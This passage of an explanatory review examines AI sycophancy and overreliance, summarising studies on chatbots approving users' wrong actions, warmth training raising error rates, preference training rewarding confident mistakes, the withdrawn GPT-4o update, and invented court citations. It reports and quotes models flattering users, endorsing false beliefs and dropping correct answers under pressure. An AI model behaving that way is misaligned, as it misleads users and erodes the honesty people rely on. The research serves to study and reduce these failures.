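| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | – | 47% |

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the example of a person who hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o wrote, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

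Cheng and colleagues report that the models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, which probably means 49 percentage points. Their chart for general advice labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39 per cent. The Decoder reads these labels as percentage points, ranging from 38 for the least approving model to 55 for the most. The average difference of 48 points puts the models at about 87 per cent, more than twice the human rate, whereas a relative increase of 48 per cent would put them at only 58 per cent.

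These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. A typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies to requests for advice. It explicitly approved of the user's action in roughly a quarter of all its replies and disapproved in about one in 25.

The human rate depends on which humans the models are compared with. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took their human answers from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected in a letter to *Science*, which published the research, that such answers may not reflect how people behave in real social situations, where they flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and less pleasant to use.

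Cheng and colleagues accept in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see AI as neutral, and they got similar results with paid online raters. They leave open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less often than strangers do.

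Meng is probably right that a friend would be kinder than a Reddit thread. But people usually know when a friend is taking their side out of loyalty, and can take that into account. Meng's objection also doesn't apply to the experiments on how sycophancy changes people, because those compare one AI reply with another.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in the place of a Reddit poster who had described a conflict and been judged in the wrong by other users. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not to.

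The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the agreeable version, in points on seven-point scales:

| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
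| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, Cheng and colleagues report that people who talked to the agreeable chatbot in the live chat rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

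The experiments had no neutral version, which people often took as approval, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from agreement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that agreement can mislead people, though the live chat is better evidence that it affects people who care about the outcome.

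Tone mattered much less than agreement. In one experiment, half the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was warm, but this was tone's only significant effect on trust. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, however, a chatty manner made false health claims more credible, so tone may matter more when people don't already have an opinion.

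Another experiment varied whether people believed a human or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the supposed human more, but replies that agreed with them changed their views about as much in both cases. This fits Gallegos and colleagues' finding that AI labels barely reduce persuasion.

People naturally trust an adviser who agrees with them. Someone who is fairly sure she was right to miss her sister's wedding will think an adviser who says so has good judgement. But agreement is evidence of good judgement only if the adviser would have disagreed had she been wrong. If a chatbot approves of half the people whom others condemn, its approval gives her little reason to feel vindicated.

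Users don't seem to notice this. Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and agreement had a larger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective. Stanford (2026), the university of most of the researchers, suggests that users don't notice partly because the models used neutral, academic language and rarely told them outright that they were right. When a user admitted that he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

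### Whether warmth has to cost accuracy

Making a chatbot warmer can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their content. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies and tested it on factual questions before and after this training.

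| Questions about | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. This was a relative increase of about 60 per cent, because the original models were wrong only 4 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the test. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages over all models and tests reach 10 points only when the user adds something to the question, such as a mistaken belief.

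When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap fell to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model, and users' anger or happiness did not significantly change it. When users gave a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London"), the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right.

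Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and four of the five did about as well on a test of general knowledge. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 percentage points. In the most informative check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the model and the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Training on these conversations therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

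Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that Ibrahim and colleagues never trained a model on the original replies, without any rewriting. They ran that test on three models, using 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. They also trained versions on warm replies and on replies whose tone suited the topic. Averaged over the three models, the shares of correct answers were:

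| Questions about | Before retraining | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone suited to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| General trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |

Training on the original replies reduced the models' accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to the mismatch between the casual, multi-turn conversations used for training and the single factual questions used for testing. However, they trained on nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues did, so the damage from the mismatch could have hidden a smaller effect of tone. Two of their three models were also small, and small models may lose more ability when retrained.

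Another of their experiments suggests that warmth does some harm by itself. They built 4,803 training examples on the same subjects as the tests, and wrote one set of replies in a warm tone throughout and another in a tone suited to each topic. The three models kept nearly all their accuracy on the misconception questions with either set. But on a test of whether a model sticks to its beliefs under pressure, training on the uniformly warm replies lowered all three scores, by 9 to 23 percentage points. With the suited tone, two scores fell by 6 and 8 points and one rose by 20. The sets differed in more than tone, because the second included firm replies to users seeking agreement.

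Instructions can also limit how much accuracy a chatbot loses by being warm. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. It got its best trivia score when they told it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. So a warm chatbot can be accurate, but being warm in every reply seems risky when an accurate answer would contradict the user.

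### How preference training rewards a confident mistake

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually give it preference training, which steers it towards answers that judges prefer. The judges, who may be people or other AI models, see two answers to the same question and choose one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, while keeping it fairly close to the model they started with.

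Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula to connect scores with choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers, and the formula has no term for whether either answer is true. If the rewards are equal, each answer wins half the comparisons. The larger the difference, the more often the answer with the higher reward wins.

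Suppose answer A is wrong but confident, while B is right but hedged. Judges spot the error 40 per cent of the time and then choose B. Otherwise they choose A, because it sounds more sure of itself. The wrong answer therefore wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and the reward model has to give it a higher score:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Further training can turn this modest preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the process in which

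new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

and β measures how hard the developers push towards high rewards. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, it will give the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, 88 per cent when β is 5 and 98 per cent when β is 10. If the judges had caught 70 per cent of the errors, the wrong answer would have earned 0.85 less than the right one, and with β at 5 the model would give it only about 1 per cent of the time. In this example, the training helps or harms depending on whether the judges catch more than half of the errors.

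The same reasoning applies to sycophancy if A agrees with a user's mistake and B corrects it. Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

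They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training can therefore teach a model to correct users as well as to flatter them, if the judges reward correction.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges might favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. They expect the second problem to be worst when the user also rates the answers, although they did not test this. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would exactly cancel the wrong answer's advantage. Such agreement is hard to detect reliably, because an answer can support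 a belief just by including some facts and leaving out others.

### Sycophancy from other stages of training

Some sycophancy appears before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already leaned towards an answer the user suggested in the question, and they gave a professor's suggestion more weight than an unreliable stranger's. This deference can be reasonable, since a professor's opinion is evidence.

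When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their answer. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often. The finished models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly, even though the user had given no reason for doubt.

Developers usually train a model to imitate example conversations before any preference training. In one family of models, Tülu 3, the version trained only on examples gave in most often, and preference training then made it give in less. In another, OLMo 2, the problem grew at every stage. Developers may need to fix the example conversations as well as the ratings.

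Finished models were also much more likely to adopt a wrong answer when the user suggested it after they had answered. "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52 per cent of their correct answers when it came with the question, and 61 to 100 per cent when it came after the model's answer. Yao and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers given without reasoning, so chatbots that work through a problem first may be harder to sway.

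### Why tests reward guessing

Developers also encourage unjustified confidence by using benchmarks that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore favour models that guess.

A penalty for wrong answers would change this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect to score

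p − k(1 − p)

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets t = k ÷ (1 + k) and solves for k:

k = t ÷ (1 − t)

| Answer only if more confident than | Points lost for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 per cent threshold, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67 per cent confidence.

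Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. A model with 80 per cent confidence in an answer should then give it when the threshold is 75 per cent and decline when it is 90. They want developers to make this change in the main benchmarks, because a few separate honesty tests will have little effect if the well-known rankings still reward guessing. They repeat their argument against scoring by accuracy alone in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

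The derivation shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of chatbots' overconfidence comes from benchmarks or whether new scoring would outweigh the influence of judges who prefer confident answers. Users might also dislike a chatbot that often says it doesn't know.

Models hedge more often when they are wrong, but not by enough to help readers much. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 24.7 per cent of models' wrong answers contained a hedge, compared with 11.1 per cent of their right ones. When models answered questions that left out something essential, such as which person or place was meant, they mentioned the gap or stated their assumption only 5.7 per cent of the time.

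### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users had at the time. It began to withdraw the update three days later and explained how the problem had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

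Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes, which had each looked helpful separately, had together weakened the main reward that was keeping sycophancy in check. According to The Decoder, the company admitted relying too heavily on short-term feedback, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

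OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments may explain why the trial with users did not reveal the sycophancy. People rate agreeable answers more highly, so a trial that measures whether they like a model may well favour the sycophantic version. Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much each change contributed.

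### What developers now ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic want their chatbots to be both warm and honest. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a "warm relationship" with users. Both companies also publish rules against sycophancy. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to change their position just to agree with a user. The models may sympathise with the reasons for a user's view, but the facts they give should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

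Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has similar rules. Claude may choose what to emphasise and may put bad news kindly, but it must not mislead people to spare their feelings. Anthropic also asks it to express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and not to flatter users or encourage them to depend on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

Current models still fall short of these rules. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for both sycophancy and the opposite fault of withholding support that the user deserved, in conversations over several messages. The models were often sycophantic but rarely withheld deserved support. Seven of the eight did so in at most 5.5 per cent of the conversations that tested for it.

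An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight models less sycophantic, but it also made seven significantly colder. In a smaller test with four models, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder. A developer who measures only sycophancy could therefore conclude that a model has improved without noticing that it has become colder.

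## How often do people follow wrong answers, and when is reliance excessive?

When researchers secretly make a chatbot give wrong answers, most people who ask it for help adopt them. People usually can't tell in advance which answers are wrong, and anyone who follows an adviser that is right 95 per cent of the time will accept some wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance even when accepting it was reasonable. To judge whether reliance is excessive, it is more useful to ask whether the answer was worth checking, given how often the chatbot is wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

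### Chatbots that were secretly right or wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in all. The experiments used seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which often prompts quick wrong answers. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

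In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. For each question, a hidden instruction made GPT-4o give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People with access to the chat opened it for just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of the right answers and 79.8 per cent of the wrong ones.

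| Questions people got right | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to a right answer raised accuracy by about 25 points, and access to a wrong one lowered it by about 14. These figures include questions for which people never opened the chat.

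The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without AI. If the people who opened the chat were as good at the questions as those who had no AI, the chatbot's wrong answers cut their accuracy from about 46 to about 19 per cent. On that assumption, only about a third of the wrong answers they adopted replaced a right answer they would otherwise have given.

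People with access to the chat were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without AI. Their confidence did not fall significantly as GPT-4o gave more wrong answers. Their accuracy averaged about 51 per cent, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people without AI.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. Without AI, their accuracy was 32.6 per cent, compared with 46.9 per cent for people with no time limit. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when GPT-4o was right and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. Even with the time limit, people using a correct chatbot did much better than people who had neither AI nor a limit. Some of the drop in accuracy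 under the time limit occurred because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned straight away whether they had got it right. When they asked the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. But payment and feedback improved accuracy even more when people had no AI, so wrong advice left accuracy 19 points below the no-AI level in the paid group and 12 points below it in the unpaid group. These two estimates are imprecise because each person answered only one question without AI. Shaw and Nave also introduced payment and feedback together, so the separate effect of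 each is unknown.

Across all three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. People who enjoy thinking hard, and people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test, were less likely to do so.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Across the experiments, when people had asked for help and received a wrong answer, they adopted it 73.2 per cent of the time, overrode it correctly 19.7 per cent of the time, and overrode it with another wrong answer 7.1 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave count adopting the wrong answer as surrender and correctly overriding it as offloading. But these outcomes are weak evidence of how hard someone thought. A person who worked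 through the bat-and-ball problem, made the usual mistake and found that GPT-4o agreed would count as having surrendered.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Another way to respond to a hard question is to decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when an AI is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these questions wrong almost every time. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer:

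| How people got the AI's answer | Unpaid, no AI | Unpaid, with AI | Paid, no AI | Paid, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Recorded, on request, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Recorded, on request, with reminders of the payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Recorded, shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

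The largest fall in "I don't know" answers was from 44 to 3 per cent, but they nearly disappeared in every experiment, even when nobody had asked for the AI's answer. In the unpaid groups that Marcoccia and colleagues scored for accuracy, people got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. The AI must therefore have led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right, as well as leading others to answer when they would otherwise have written "I don't know". Average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

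In the paid groups, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with access to AI, payment reduced how often they asked it and raised the share of questions they got right, for example from 11 to 16 per cent. In two of the three experiments with payment, it also raised their share of "I don't know" answers by about six percentage points. They still declined far too rarely. Under the payment rule, the average person in the experiment with reminders would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

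### Was it unreasonable to follow the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But whether it was sensible to delegate depended on what participants could know. Most had probably used chatbots that answer film questions well, and when the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often got every question right except the hardest.

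Under the payment rule, answering pays whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. The paid participants with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but that estimate was wrong. The experiments are good evidence that people have trouble noticing when a chatbot can't answer reliably, but weaker evidence that they stop caring whether they know. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

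In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, access to GPT-4o raised people's average accuracy from 46 to 51 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong. If people behaved the same way with other chatbots, access would help whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. With a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, their average accuracy would be 69 per cent. People would still gain from rejecting the chatbot's wrong answers, but refusing to use it at all would leave them worse off.

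Some people also adjust for an AI's known faults instead of simply deferring to it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that AI advice brought people's choices closer together, even though the AI slanted its arguments towards each user's existing view. It suggests that people expect the slant and correct for it, though those who underestimate it correct too little.

### How often chatbots are wrong

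Whether people defer too much to a chatbot depends on how often it is wrong, which varies widely with the question. In Sánchez's 2026 tests, described earlier, current models wrongly answered 3 to 16 per cent of simple questions about charts and 19 to 32 per cent of questions about a folder of documents, some of which were irrelevant.

The available figures for health and news come from an older model, GPT-4o. It chose the wrong course of action for about 35 per cent of the medical scenarios in the Oxford experiment, even when given all the details. When a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked it to tell real news pictures and headlines from AI-made ones, it misjudged 6 of 55 items, even with web search. In law, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised research tools also hallucinated,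 at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, although they look up documents before answering.

These figures can't be taken as the error rate for an ordinary user's questions, because researchers tend to choose hard questions, whereas many people ask easy ones, and the best models have improved since GPT-4o. They do show why "chatbots are usually right" is a poor guide to any particular subject.

### Rejecting right answers

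People also make mistakes by ignoring good advice, and this matters more as chatbots improve. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where each question had only one right answer, people rejected 7.3 per cent of the right answers they had asked for.

If people kept rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones at these rates, but the chatbot was right 95 per cent of the time, they would reject about 69 right answers and accept about 40 wrong ones out of every 1,000. Underreliance would cause more mistakes than overreliance if the chatbot were right more than about 92 per cent of the time. Real users might well become less suspicious of such a chatbot. Still, researchers who plant errors in half of the answers will see far more overreliance than underreliance.

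Participants left the chat closed for nearly half of the questions that GPT-4o would have answered correctly. This isn't underreliance in the strict sense, because they had no answer to reject, but it can be just as harmful. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) cites earlier research in which people who were confident in their own skill made little use of AI even when it was reliable. People also underuse advice from other humans. They typically move only about a third of the way towards it when they would do better to move halfway, according to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite.

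### When an answer is worth checking

A user who can check an answer doesn't have to choose between blind acceptance and rejection. Checking is worthwhile when

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose acting on a wrong answer would waste 100 minutes, and a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80 per cent of errors. If the chatbot is right 95 per cent of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. At 99 per cent accuracy, it saves only 0.8 minutes and isn't worth doing. The average time saved equals the time spent checking when accuracy is 97.5 per cent.

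Here is what happens over 1,000 answers:

| | 95% accurate, all checked | 99% accurate, none checked | 99% accurate, all checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Minutes lost to errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Minutes spent checking | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total minutes lost | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,200 |

A user who sensibly stops checking when the chatbot improves will let through exactly as many errors as before. She benefits because she saves the time she spent checking, but people who are harmed by her errors and don't share that saving are no better off. If an error wasted 1,000 minutes instead of 100, checking would be worth the time even at 99 per cent accuracy.

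The value of checking an answer depends as much on the chance of finding an error as on the chance that there is one. At 95 per cent accuracy, a check that found only 30 per cent of errors would save 1.5 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes it takes. Rarer errors may well be harder to find, because developers tend to notice and fix obvious mistakes, so a larger share of the remaining ones may be plausible. A reader who has checked fifty answers without finding an error will probably also read the next one less carefully. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* similarly argues that people may stop checking once AI is accurate often enough, but it supports this with examples rather than measurements.

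Omissions are especially hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong. Axios describes a Yale study in which AI-drafted medical notes often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted. To test whether people notice such gaps, Colombatto and colleagues asked 200 US adults to plan events such as a camping trip, and offered them a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed a key step. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but failed to check it thoroughly and missed important information. Because participants chose whether to take the advice, those who did may have been less careful planners to begin with. In a second experiment with 300 people, the researchers randomly assigned who received advice, and seeing it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

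### Invented citations in court

Lawyers who file invented citations are the clearest cases of excessive reliance, because checking whether a case exists is quick and nearly always gives a definite answer. If a chatbot invented one citation in a hundred, a brief with 20 of its citations would have an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.99²⁰). Checking all 20 might take 40 minutes, while American courts imposed penalties of $1,000 to $17,200 for invented citations in several cases in April and May 2026 alone.

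Those penalties appear in a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. The database held about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). A separate British list, kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

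Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that in most of Charlotin's cases, the people responsible were representing themselves. They may not know where to look up a case, or that a chatbot can invent one. But professionals make the same mistake, like the lawyers mentioned earlier whose brief cited six invented cases. In April 2026, a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on decisions that didn't exist.

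The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". But recent counts may still grow. The four quarterly figures and the 712 from December add up to only 2,102, so he presumably found some 230 older cases later.

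The database can't show how often lawyers rely on AI too much. It mostly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. It also doesn't count filings in which people used AI without trouble.

Fewer invented cases does not necessarily mean fewer errors. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose opponents complained that his brief contained invented quotations. He filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases said. Catching such an error requires reading the case, which takes longer than looking up its name and is less certain to succeed.

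Scientists also cite work that doesn't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

### Signs of overreliance in how people work

Court records show overreliance only after it has caused harm. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of it while people were still working. They recruited 77 people through two universities and gave them a chatbot with plausible errors planted in its answers. Participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip while software recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers measured overreliance by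 how far the planted errors influenced participants' final work.

People who adopted more of the errors tended to skip the instructions, paste whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's answer. Some hesitated over an error and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the error. People who adopted fewer errors read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted.

These are correlations, and the conditions encouraged copying. Participants needed the chatbot to finish within the time limits, and the researchers had told them to use it. Pasting a correct answer is also efficient. A program that warned everyone who pasted a long passage would mostly interrupt people who had nothing to correct, unless the chatbot was often wrong.

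### Effects over several weeks

Most experiments last less than an hour, so they can't show whether people who use AI for weeks get worse at judging answers on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. Before the study began, the MIT researchers removed the six items in their news test that GPT-4o had misjudged.

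In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four news items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, but people kept about 19 per cent of their initial wrong judgments.

In the last session, people's accuracy on new items after talking to the AI was 15.3 points lower than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from failing to spot fake items. But accuracy at the start of a session, before anyone had talked to the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval, a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). A lasting loss of skill should have shown up there too. The larger fall may reflect tiredness, or a habit of relying on the AI that wears off between sessions.

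Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, an account from MIT, gives the decline as 15 points "compared to before the study started", but the baseline was actually a test that people took after their first conversations with the AI. The study also had no group that did the same tests without AI, so it can't show that AI caused either decline. In an earlier experiment by the same team, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), 80 people's accuracy rose from about 60 to 90 per cent with AI and returned to 60 per cent without it, so they had learned nothing lasting but hadn't got worse.

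The evidence that people fail to learn is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lose skills they already had. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI for maths problems spent less time on them and retained less. It reports no similar loss from calculators and spreadsheets, which also saved time, and suggests that students used AI to replace reasoning as well as arithmetic. Students who never learn to solve a problem themselves will also find it harder to notice when the chatbot gets one wrong.

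## What helps people rely on AI answers to the right degree?

Many remedies make people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI, but most of these also make people accept fewer right ones. Whether users end up better off then depends on how accurate the AI is.

### A test for remedies

A remedy for overreliance should reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Suppose a user accepts 90 per cent of a chatbot's right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones, and a general warning lowers these rates to 80 and 60 per cent. She trusts the chatbot less but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap between the two rates is still 20 points. A researcher who measured only overreliance would still call the warning a success. If the chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time, and she gets half of the questions right when she rejects its answer, her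 score falls from 79 out of 100 to 76.

A remedy can also raise both rates and leave the gap almost unchanged, as clarifying questions did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

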